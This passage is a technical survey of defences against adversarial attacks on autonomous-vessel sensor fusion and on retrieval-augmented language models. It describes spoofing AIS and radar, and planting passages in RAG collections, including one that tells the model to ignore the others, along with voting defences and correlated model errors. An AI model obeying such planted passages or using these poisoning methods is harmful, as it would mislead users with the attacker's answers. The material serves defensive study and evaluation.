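The detectors described so far look for signs of tampering in the input. On a vessel, the software can also compare camera data with data from other sensors, because a real ship reflects radar and, if it is large, normally broadcasts its position. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) presents a method called Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), which turns such comparisons into a confidence score. The score rises when other sensors support a detection and falls when they don't.

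The system was tested on data collected between 2022 and 2024 by the *Bauza*, an uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth controls from shore. It shows the score to the remote operator and leaves every contact (an object that a sensor appears to have found) on the screen.

### What each sensor adds, and how to deceive it

A camera shows what an object looks like and what direction it is in, but it measures distance poorly and is of little use in fog or at night.

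Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. It measures an object's distance and direction and gives a rough idea of its size, but it doesn't identify the object. To create a false radar contact, an attacker has to transmit a false echo or put a reflecting object in the water. Walter and colleagues assume that imitating the echo of a large ship is very hard, and much of the method's protection depends on that assumption.

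Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to report their identity number, position, course and dimensions by radio. Receivers have no built-in way to authenticate these reports. Walter and colleagues count sending false reports among the easiest attacks to develop.

A ship can also broadcast a false position unintentionally, because false satellite signals can cause errors in the navigation receiver that supplies the position. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) measures such spoofing in worldwide ship traffic. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) searched AIS reports for implausible jumps in position and kept only the events in which several ships jumped from one area to another. They found recurring patterns in the Baltic and the Black Sea, and around Haifa, Murmansk and Moscow. Ordinary faults, such as gaps in the data, can still pass both filters,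 and AIS reports alone don't establish who was responsible.

False satellite signals can also spoil the comparison between sensors. If they shift only the vessel's own position by 500 metres, the software will draw every genuine AIS contact 500 metres away from its radar echo. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check the vessel's own position by extracting the shoreline from the radar image and matching it to the electronic chart. This gives a position that doesn't depend on satellites. In tests using sea-trial data with simulated spoofing, the method could detect a false position in time and isolate it.

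Another check compares the radio signal of an AIS message with earlier recordings of the ship whose identity number it carries. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) tested this on 33 vessels, each using another's identity number. At least ten days after the original recordings, the AUROC for telling false identities from true ones was 0.991. A test of whether the transmitter belonged to any known vessel was no better than chance, because all the impostors were known vessels. Even a perfect fingerprint would confirm only the sender's identity, so the reported position could still be false.

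### Three checks on each contact

The DFCR system combines the camera image, the radar display and the AIS chart into a single picture. Three object-detection networks, one trained for each sensor, search this picture and give each contact a class, a bounding box and a confidence score. The AIS network's score measures only how clearly the chart shows a ship symbol. A false AIS report produces the same symbol as a true one, so the network can correctly detect the symbol with high confidence when there is no ship. Walter and colleagues designed three checks to address this problem.

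A contact passes the multisensor match if its class and box agree well enough with a contact from another sensor. For example, a ship that AIS places within radar range should have a radar echo, so a missing echo counts against the AIS contact.

The position check needs a common set of coordinates, because the radar and the chart show the sea from above and the camera shows it from the side. A homography is a 3 × 3 matrix H that converts points on one flat surface to the matching points on another:

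$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ w \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (x', y') = \left(\frac{u}{w}, \frac{v}{w}\right)$$

Dividing by w produces perspective, in which distant objects appear closer together near the horizon. The conversion isn't exact, so Walter and colleagues centre a two-dimensional normal distribution on each contact and use it to judge how well another contact's position fits.

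On a small vessel the distance error can be large. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above flat water and a buoy 200 metres away appears 0.86 degrees below the horizon. If the bow pitches by half a degree and H stays the same, the software places the buoy at about 126 or 478 metres, depending on whether the bow pitches up or down. The pitch affects the buoy's estimated bearing much less. A tolerance wide enough for such errors would also allow a false camera contact to be matched with a radar echo hundreds of metres from it, if both are on the same bearing.

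The metadata check deals with an attacker who falsifies two sensors together. He broadcasts an AIS report for an oil tanker and places a buoy at the reported position, so that the radar finds an echo there. In earlier testing, Walter and colleagues found that a coordinated attack of this kind could fool a basic fusion system. But a buoy's echo is much smaller than a tanker's, so the check compares the dimensions in the AIS report with the size of the echo. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples:

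$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here x holds the sizes from the two sensors. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to leave a wide margin between plausible and anomalous pairs, with a penalty for examples inside the margin or on the wrong side. Only the sign affects the score, so a barely plausible pair counts as much as a perfect match.

### Adding and subtracting fixed amounts

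Each check then adds a fixed amount to the confidence score or subtracts it. Let S₀ be the network's own confidence, δₖ the amount for check k, and rₖ either +1 for a pass or −1 for a failure. The score after check k is

$$S_k = \min\big(\max(S_{k-1} + r_k\,\delta_k,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

The minimum and maximum cut the score off at 0 and 1. The rule applies to each network separately, so a ship that all three networks detect has three scores.

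Walter and colleagues also give a closed formula, which adds up all the adjustments first and clamps the total once:

$$S_{\text{final}} = \min\Big(\max\Big(S_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} r_k\,\delta_k,\ 0\Big),\ 1\Big)$$

The two versions can give different results, for example when a contact starts at 0.75, the amounts are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the contact passes the first two checks but fails the third.

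| Step | Step-by-step algorithm | Closed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Passes multisensor match (+0.3) | 1.05, clamped to 1.0 | 1.05 |
| Passes position check (+0.2) | 1.2, clamped to 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Fails metadata check (−0.2) | 0.8 | 1.05, clamped to 1.0 |

The step-by-step algorithm discards anything above 1, so the later penalty lowers the score by its full amount, whereas the closed formula keeps the surplus of 0.25, which offsets the penalty. The algorithm's result also depends on the order of the checks. If the metadata check came first, the score would go from 0.75 to 0.55, then to 0.85 and finally to 1.0.

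As with the tanker and the buoy, two sensors agree on this contact and its position, and only the size is wrong. The closed formula gives the forgery a perfect score even though it fails the metadata check, so it would pass any threshold. The algorithm gives it 0.8, so a gate set at 0.90 or 0.98 would call the officer. Anyone who builds the system from the paper should clamp the score after every check and put the metadata check last, or cap the score whenever a check fails.

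The adjusted score may also be poorly calibrated, because the developer sets the amounts by hand, judging how unusual each kind of mismatch is rather than measuring how often contacts turn out to be real. The same check is also unlikely to justify adding the same amount to every score, because the implied cut in the share of false contacts depends on the starting score. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.7 implies that the share falls from 50% to 30%, a cut of two fifths, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.95 implies a fall from 25% to 5%, a cut of four fifths.

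Clamping also loses information about the order of the scores. The detection software started with a default cut-off of 0.3, and the amounts above add up to 0.7, so every contact that passes all three checks ends at exactly 1, whether it started at 0.3 or 0.95. Every contact that starts at 0.7 or below and fails all three ends at 0. The rule also counts much of the same evidence twice, because a contact with no counterpart usually fails both the multisensor match and the position check.

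A developer can avoid most of this by storing the original confidence and the results of the three checks separately. The checks can pass or fail in only eight combinations, so a log of contacts that people have verified would show how often contacts with each combination are real objects. The developer could then use those frequencies, or likelihood ratios estimated from the same log, in place of the fixed amounts.

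### Four experiments

In four experiments, Walter and colleagues compared DFCR with a baseline, the networks' own confidence. A real contact should score 1 and a false one 0. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and that ideal value, so lower is better.

| Test | DFCR | Baseline | Conventional defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.121 | 0.171 | – |
| Perturbation of the whole picture | 0.323 | 0.499 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
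| Patch aimed at the camera network | 0.000 | 0.254 | 0.199 (training on patches) |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.000 | 0.513 | – |
| Three false signals | 0.514 | 0.645 | – |
| Five false signals | 0.444 | 0.622 | – |

The clean test used 300 images, and all the contacts in it were real. A system that gave every contact a score of 1 would have had no error, so the test doesn't measure how well a system handles ordinary false detections, such as waves that look like boats. The DFCR errors covered a range of 0.77, so at least one real contact scored 0.23 or lower. That is below the detection software's default cut-off, which suggests that the confidence scores of some real objects fell.

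The perturbation test used a black-box attack in which an evolutionary algorithm produced up to 500 generations of altered pictures, favouring those that raised the AIS and radar networks' confidence in objects that weren't there. DFCR cut the error by 35%, but the average score of the false contacts fell only from 0.69 to 0.54, and at least one scored 0.92 or higher. The attack raised the AIS and radar scores together, so the false contacts may have supported each other.

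JPEG compression lowered the average to 0.33, although its results varied more from scene to scene. Walter and colleagues object that compression can erase small, distant objects such as buoys, and that other researchers have built attacks that survive it. They suggest combining DFCR with conventional defences.

The patch test was a white-box attack on the camera network alone. The false object had no radar echo or AIS report, so its score fell to zero from a baseline average of about 0.50. This perfect result follows largely from the test's design. If the deductions add up to 0.7, any contact that only the camera detects and that starts at 0.50 ends at zero, whether it is a patch or a real boat.

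A single false AIS or radar signal also had nothing to match. With three false signals, DFCR's error was only a fifth lower than the baseline's. The false contacts' average score was 0.69 with three signals and 0.64 with five. Walter and colleagues write that additional false contacts give the system more information and improve its performance, but in their results the error rises from zero with one signal to 0.514 with three. False AIS reports and false echoes may sometimes have been close enough to confirm each other. The "up to 100%" reduction in error they report for spoofing applies only to the single signal.

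The attacker did not try to raise the DFCR score in any of these experiments. Someone who knew the rule would put a reflecting object at the position given in a false AIS report and claim a ship that matches the object's size. Walter and colleagues argue that matching a tanker's size would be difficult and bring the attacker little benefit, but the attacker could claim a small boat instead. A buoy with a small boat's AIS report might pass all three checks, and a false small boat can still make a vessel change course.

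The checks also take time. On a computer with a graphics card, one pass of the unoptimised code averaged 0.098 seconds for the baseline and 0.278 seconds for DFCR. A vessel at ten knots travels about 1.4 metres in 0.278 seconds, so the delay hardly matters at sea, but it might on a drone with a weaker computer. Walter and colleagues add that an attacker could try to overload the system with large numbers of contacts. They did not test this.

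### Deceiving several sensors together

Research on attacking several sensors at once has gone further for road vehicles. Many of these vehicles combine cameras with lidar, which times laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) hid an obstacle from both. A single object can be hidden from both because its shape affects the camera image as well as the lidar points. They took a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and had a program adjust the shape of its surface until the vehicle's software no longer detected it.

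The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time in tests with three types of object and 100 recorded driving scenes for each. A lidar on a real vehicle missed the 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up, both the camera and the lidar missed the object at 85% to 90% of the 20 positions tested. In 100 simulated drives, the vehicle hit the altered cone every time and never hit a normal one. The attack was white-box, but the objects also fooled other fusion algorithms about 75% of the time.

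DFCR would not help against this attack. It adjusts the confidence of contacts that at least one network has found, and an object that every network misses has no score to adjust.

An attacker can also make two sensors show the same object when it doesn't exist. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted cars and pedestrians into camera images and lidar data at matching positions. The perception model detected 342 of the 400 false objects (85.5%). Its average confidence was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians. So a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have rejected more than half of them, but a vehicle that brakes for any detection above 0.5 would have braked for them all.

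Khan and Hasan inserted the false objects directly into the data. For a real attack, they propose an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer, which would have to deceive both sensors within the same cycle of about a tenth of a second. They built neither device. A detector is supposed to find realistic cars and pedestrians, so the result mainly shows that agreement between the sensors offers no protection against a good enough forgery. How well an attacker could produce such a forgery on a road is still unknown.

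An attacker can sometimes defeat a check between two sensors by falsifying the data from only one, because the other sensor's data can't reveal the error. A camera, for example, shows the direction of a car but gives little information about its distance. In the frustum attack of 2022, the attacker adds false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real car, but at a different distance, so the points are consistent with the camera image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that this worked against all eight perception algorithms tested, including those that combine camera and lidar. The survey also describes a 2024 attack that used a single object to cause errors in camera, lidar and radar together.

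Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles' perception systems and found that only a few targeted sensor fusion. Good results against attacks on single sensors are therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand coordinated attacks on several.

A second sensor doesn't automatically protect against an attack on the first. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar data. They attacked one sensor at a time, for instance by blurring the camera image or simulating an extra lens in front of the camera. Even moderate attacks on the camera severely degraded the models' performance, although the radar data were intact. Attacks on the radar had smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' heavy reliance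 on detailed camera features and to how the models filter and weight the sparser radar data.

These models blend the two sensors' data before producing an answer. DFCR compares finished detections, so a disagreement remains visible and can lower the score. Zhou and colleagues recommend adding such consistency checks to future fusion models, along with separate estimates of each sensor's reliability.

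### When honest sensors disagree

Comparing sensors also lowers the scores of real objects that only one of them can detect. Many small boats carry no AIS, and wooden or plastic hulls reflect radar weakly. With the amounts in the worked example, a real dinghy that the camera reports at 0.75 drops to 0.05 if it fails all three checks. The *Bauza*'s operator would still see the dinghy on the screen, but software that ignored low-scoring contacts might steer the vessel into it. A smuggler could lower the score other vessels' systems give his boat just by switching off its AIS transmitter.

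If another sensor doesn't detect a contact, that should count against the contact only if the sensor ought to have detected it. Walter and colleagues intend their checks to work this way, but each check can only pass or fail, with no neutral result for a sensor that couldn't have detected the contact.

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system that combines reports from vehicles and fixed sensors around a road junction. Each source uses its own lidar to estimate which areas it can observe. If a source doesn't report an object outside those areas, the system treats the missing report as neutral and draws no conclusion from it.

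For each object, MATE keeps a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. Its parameters, α and β, work like counts of evidence for and against the object, and the average trust is α/(α + β). MATE adds its trust in a source to α when the source reports the object, and to β when the source has a clear view but misses the object.

Suppose α and β both start at 1, and MATE assigns a trust of 0.9 to each of four sources. One source reports a pedestrian, which raises α to 1.9, and the other three don't. If all three had a clear view, β rises to 3.7 and trust in the pedestrian is 1.9/5.6, or 0.34. If a parked lorry blocked their view, β stays at 1 and trust is 1.9/2.9, or 0.66.

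MATE also updates its trust in each source based on how well the source's reports fit the objects it already trusts. Distrusted sources then have less influence. Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in a driving simulator with attackers who invented, removed or shifted objects. MATE eliminated 94% of the tracking error the attacks caused and identified compromised sources with nearly 90% accuracy.

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes this kind of defence distrust an honest source. The attack, tested on MATE and three similar systems, uses a physical object that a lidar detects from some directions but not others. One design is a hollow structure with parallel panels, which lets laser pulses through from one side and reflects them from another. All the vehicles report truthfully, but the targeted vehicle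 reports no obstacle while those around it report one, so the defence wrongly flags the targeted vehicle as the source of false data.

The defences flagged or suppressed the honest vehicle in up to 87.76% of scenarios. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell by up to 6.0 percentage points. The attacker had to know the perception model and the defence to design the object, but didn't have to break into a vehicle or send false data.

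As a first remedy, Liu and colleagues have each vehicle mark the areas where its own perception is doubtful and leave them out of the trust calculation. This cut the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100%. The underlying conflict remains, because a defence sensitive enough to catch small falsifications will also react to honest disagreements.

The University of Oxford's *Securely Fusing Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Data for Maritime Domain Awareness*, a project which runs until January 2027, aims to combine ships' AIS reports with satellite radar images. The planned system will assign each detection a confidence score and automatically determine when it needs more data. For the dinghy, requesting more data would be better than assigning a score of 0.05, because a missing AIS report is weak evidence that a small boat isn't there.

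## Checking an answer against other documents and models

Systems that work from text can check an answer by comparing documents with each other or by putting the same question to several models. Suppose a ship's agent asks an assistant for the greatest draught (depth of hull below the waterline) that a harbour accepts. The assistant's language model may never have learned the figure, so the assistant searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that best match the question. This design, which many AI search engines use, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can get a page into the collection can try to change the answer.

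### Planting a passage

A planted passage must match the question closely enough for the search to return it, and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that added five such passages per question to a collection of about 2.7 million texts and produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), the system in those tests retrieved five passages per question, so the planted ones could fill all five places, leaving no genuine passage to compare them with.

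A single planted passage is often enough to change a model's answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) put one passage containing a command among ten retrieved ones, and two language models then gave the attacker's answer to between 66% and 97% of short questions. *Architecture Matters* describes AuthChain, a single-document attack that works without a command, relying on a chain of apparent evidence and an authoritative tone. The model usually reads all the passages in one prompt, which helps the attacker because one passage can contain an instruction to ignore the others.

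### One passage, one vote

RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, has the model answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. The model may reply "I don't know" if a passage doesn't help. For multiple-choice questions, the program ignores those replies and returns the most common remaining answer.

Suppose five genuine passages all give the harbour's limit as 9 metres, and an attacker wants the assistant to answer 11. Each passage the attacker plants pushes the lowest-ranked genuine one out of the top five. The last column adds a gate that lets the system act only if the winning answer leads by more than one vote.

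| Planted passages | Votes for 9 m | Votes for 11 m | Majority answer | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 m | acts |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 m | acts |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 m | calls a person |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 m | calls a person |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 m | acts, wrongly |

The genuine passages outvote one planted passage but not three. The gate's rule allows for one planted passage. If the attacker planted at most t passages, removing them reduces the winning answer's lead by at most t, so a lead of more than t means that answer is also ahead among the genuine passages. With three planted passages, the rule's assumption is false, but the lead happens to be small enough for the gate to stop. With four, the gate acts on the wrong figure.

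Xiang and colleagues' certificate does a similar calculation in advance, on clean passages. If an attacker can add k′ passages to a list of k, the top k − k′ clean passages stay in the list whatever the attacker writes. The program counts the votes from those passages, and if the leading answer is more than k′ votes ahead, no planted text can change the result. In the harbour example, the certificate covers two planted passages, because the remaining count is three votes to none. It does not cover three, because the count is then two to none and the lead is too small.

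Disagreement among the original passages weakens the certificate. Suppose three of the five, including the lowest-ranked, give 9 metres, one outdated page gives 11, and one gives no figure. A single planted passage that displaces the lowest-ranked one and gives 11 ties the vote at two each.

Voting is harder when answers are free text, because "9 metres" and "the limit is nine metres" don't match. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model then answers again using only those keywords. With ten answers and the default settings for short questions, a keyword needs two votes, so a single planted passage can't introduce a word that none of the other answers contains. But it can supply the second vote for a word that only one other answer contains. Computing the certificate therefore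 requires testing every combination of such words and taking the worst resulting answer.

A second version adds up the model's probabilities for each possible next word across the passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so each planted passage can reduce the leading word's margin by at most 1. This version needs access to the model's probabilities, while the keyword version works with any model.

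### What the certificate is worth

With one planted passage among ten, the Mistral-7B model with RobustRAG had a certified accuracy of 71% on multiple-choice questions, meaning it would answer that share correctly whatever the planted passage contained, even if the attacker knew the defence. Its accuracy without an attack was 81%. On short free-text questions, certified accuracy was between 26% and 38% for the two models in the main tests. Certified accuracy falls to zero if the attacker controls five of the ten passages.

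Certified accuracy is a lower bound. The keyword version on Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 38% on one set of questions, but it got 72% right under the command attack. An attacker who designs text against RobustRAG might lower accuracy more than that command did, but can't push it below 38% with one passage. The certificate also applies only to a test set, because calculating it requires clean passages and the right answer. An operator can't issue one for a live question and has to rely on something like the margin rule.

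Estimates of the accuracy loss differ. Xiang and colleagues found little loss on most short questions (at worst 7 points out of 100) and a loss of 1 to 15 points on written biographies. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) measured larger losses for the keyword version, up to 10 points on short questions and 14 to 20 on biographies. Three of RobustRAG's designers also worked on that paper, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the difference.

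ReliabilityRAG keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose documents. A small language model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. The main model then reads those documents in full, rather than keywords from them. If two sets are equally large, the program picks the one with the higher search rank. In one example with two planted documents among five, documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are 1, 2 and 5. The program picks the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5.

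Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 on biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG scored 81 and RobustRAG scored 61. When the lowest-ranked of ten passages contained an injected command, ordinary RAG fell to 10, while ReliabilityRAG scored 79 and RobustRAG still scored 61.

The guarantee is harder to rely on. If the contradiction check never errs, the method selects exactly the honest documents as long as they are a majority. If the check can err, the theorem requires the attacker to control at most a fifth of the documents, and it limits how often the check may find a contradiction between two honest answers. With m honest documents, that rate must be below 1/(2m), or about 6% for eight documents and 1.25% for forty. The model that Shen and colleagues use labels about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. Those figures also reflect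 other kinds of error, but they give little reason to assume that false contradictions are rare enough.

The two teams also disagree about whether to trust a document's rank. Xiang and colleagues don't, because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making the top ranks hard to manipulate. That argument is reasonable for a large web search engine, but it doesn't apply to a company's collection of support tickets if rank there measures only how well a text matches the question, since the attacker writes the text.

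*PRA-RAG* (2026) represents combinations of passages as points in a space of meanings and picks a centre that covers a majority of them. It reports attack success rates as low as 1%. Its certificate bounds how far planted passages can shift the meaning, but doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

### Three pages by one author

If each passage counts as one vote, an attacker who writes three pages gets three votes. Websites that copy each other cause the same problem without an attacker. In an example from *Data Fusion* (2015), two of five sources copy a third, so an error in the third can win by three votes to two.

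Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calculates what a second report is worth. Suppose a yes-or-no claim is as likely true as false, and a source that is right 70% of the time supports it. The probability that the claim is true is 0.70. If a second source of the same quality agrees independently, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.845$$

If the second report is a copy of the first, the confidence stays at 0.70. A copy and an independent report can have identical text, so no rule that looks only at the text can always give the right probability. Treating five copies as independent would produce a confidence of 0.986, enough to pass a threshold of 0.98 even though they all come from one mediocre source.

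Removing passages that look alike doesn't solve this. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by similarity. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources changed it by 0.04. An attacker can therefore get more votes by having a language model reword his page, and two honest pages with similar wording may be counted as one vote.

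Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared wording. Accurate sources agree on the truth without copying, as *Data Fusion* points out, but they rarely make the same long list of errors. Looking for shared mistakes requires many claims from each source, and an attacker's new pages may each contain only one.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026), which borrows from the Islamic tradition of grading chains of transmission, counts a second source as support only if its chain is separate. Pages with the same author or upstream source don't qualify. In the harbour example, the attacker's three pages therefore count as one vote, and the two honest pages outvote them two to one. But if both honest pages copied their figure from the same port notice, they also count as one vote, and a person has to settle the tie.

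Records of origin can be false or incomplete. The attacker can register three websites under three names, and Bara notes that even truthful records can't rule out a common cause that nobody recorded. A cautious operator could give separate votes only to publishers known in advance and a single joint vote to all pages from other publishers. This would ignore some honest agreement among those pages, but writing more of them would no longer help the attacker.

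### Three models with one weakness

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of cases.

Now suppose that a shared weakness makes all three fail in 5% of cases. To keep the individual error rate at 10%, each model must be wrong in about 5.3% of the other cases, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10. If those remaining errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is

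$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

Joint failure is now 50 times as common, although testing any single model would give the same result as before. A unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time when errors are independent, but 94% of the time with the shared weakness, which is below the 0.98 threshold.

Adding models doesn't remove the shared part. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a lower limit for the error of a majority vote. It gives each model a hidden score for every question, partly common to all models and partly its own, and counts an error when the score is too low. If each model has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate with unlimited models is

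$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 3.5%.

### How often language models err together

When two models both get a question wrong, they might still give different answers, which would warn the operator. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often such pairs give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated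 connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Newer studies measure how often models fail on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time instead of the predicted 99.99%. Some of these errors may reflect unclear questions, because the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

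Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included three leading models of 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data. All three studies convert the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

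$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The shared weakness in the worked example corresponds to a correlation of 0.47, which is lower than Hossain and colleagues found among the three leading models. Mixing strong and weak models adds independence, but not necessarily accuracy. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. The mixed panel did better on a second dataset.

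A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

All of these correlations were measured on ordinary questions. An attacker looks for the 5% of cases where the models fail together and sends only those, so the joint failure rate on those inputs can approach 100%.

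### Independence when someone is trying to break it

Sources that are independent on ordinary inputs may not be independent under attack. Three conditions matter. The first is separate origin, which means that neither source got its answer from the other or from a shared third source. Three models that read the same forged page about a harbour can all understand it correctly and still be wrong about the harbour, so their agreement is evidence only of what the page says.

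The assistant also needs to access the sources by separate routes, so that an attacker can't tamper with both in the same place. A port authority's notice and a shipping newspaper may have separate origins, but if the assistant reads both from a database that the attacker can edit, one break-in is enough to change both. If the assistant checked the notice through a direct connection to the port, the attacker would have to attack a second system.

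Finally, an input that fools one of the two sources being compared shouldn't also fool the other. Using models from different vendors is only weak evidence of this, since text written to fool Jev also fooled other models. A lookup in an official register is a better check on a language model, because persuasive wording doesn't affect it. Radar is likewise a useful check on a camera, because the two tend to fail in different ways.

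A low measured correlation between sources doesn't show that they fail in different ways. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of models, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. An operator should run attacked inputs through all the sources and count how often they fail together.

### What agreement costs the attacker

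Agreement is still useful because it increases the number of things an attacker must control, from one of the five harbour passages to three. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, similarly, a majority vote of models stays right if more than half of them keep the right answer under every change the attacker is allowed to make. The models' errors don't have to be independent for this to hold, but a shared weakness can leave too few models that withstand the attack.

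Even with the shared weakness, requiring all three models to agree cuts wrong actions from 10% to 5% of cases, though this is still far above the expected 0.1%. About 14% of cases then go to a person because the models disagree. The requirement also makes it easier for an attacker to flood the reviewers, since he needs to change only one model's answer.

Requiring two votes out of three would make flooding harder but wrong actions easier. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) sets the number of votes by weighing the harm of wrongly accepting against the harm of wrongly rejecting. It uses a statistical model fitted to the measured errors of 28 language models, which allows errors to be more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. For a gate, the measurements should include attacked cases, because errors will be less independent under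 attack and a threshold fitted to ordinary errors would not account for that.

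## Combining the evidence and choosing the action

The vessel's software may have a camera score, an AIS report and a radar display for the same spot on the water, and must decide whether to hold course, slow down, turn or call the officer. The DFCR system combines such signals by adding and subtracting fixed amounts. Bayes' rule instead uses how often each sensor reports a ship that is there and how often it reports one that isn't, and an operator can check these rates against a log of verified contacts.

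### The ship, step by step

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence E multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{ship} \mid E)}{P(\text{no ship} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{ship})}{P(\text{no ship})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{ship})}{P(E \mid \text{no ship})}$$

Suppose the camera shows a faint shape, and one in five such shapes in the vessel's log turned out to be a ship. The prior probability is 0.2, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. AIS reports a ship 90% of the time when one is there and 1% of the time when none is, so an AIS report has a likelihood ratio of 90. Radar shows nothing 10% of the time when a ship is there and 95% of the time when none is, so if the radar shows nothing, the ratio is 0.10/0.95.

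If AIS reports a ship but the radar detects nothing, the odds that a ship is present are 0.25 × 90 × 0.10/0.95 = 2.37, which is a probability of 2.37/3.37, or 0.70.

That result uses a false-report rate from ordinary traffic. Suppose somebody broadcasts a false report 10% of the time when no ship is there. The chance of an AIS report without a ship is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109. The likelihood ratio of the report drops from 90 to 8.3, the odds of a ship drop to 0.22, and the probability drops to 0.18.

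If both sensors report a ship, the radar's ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, and the probability is 0.97 even with the spoofing. But this assumes that the radar's false contacts have nothing to do with the false AIS reports. Add a 2% chance that an attacker fakes both reports for an absent ship. Both sensors then report an absent ship with probability

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.109 \times 0.05 = 0.0253$$

and a real one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The ratio for the pair is 32, the odds are 8.0, and the probability falls to 0.89.

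| Reports | No spoofing | AIS spoofing | AIS spoofing and joint attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS and radar | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| AIS only | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Radar only | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

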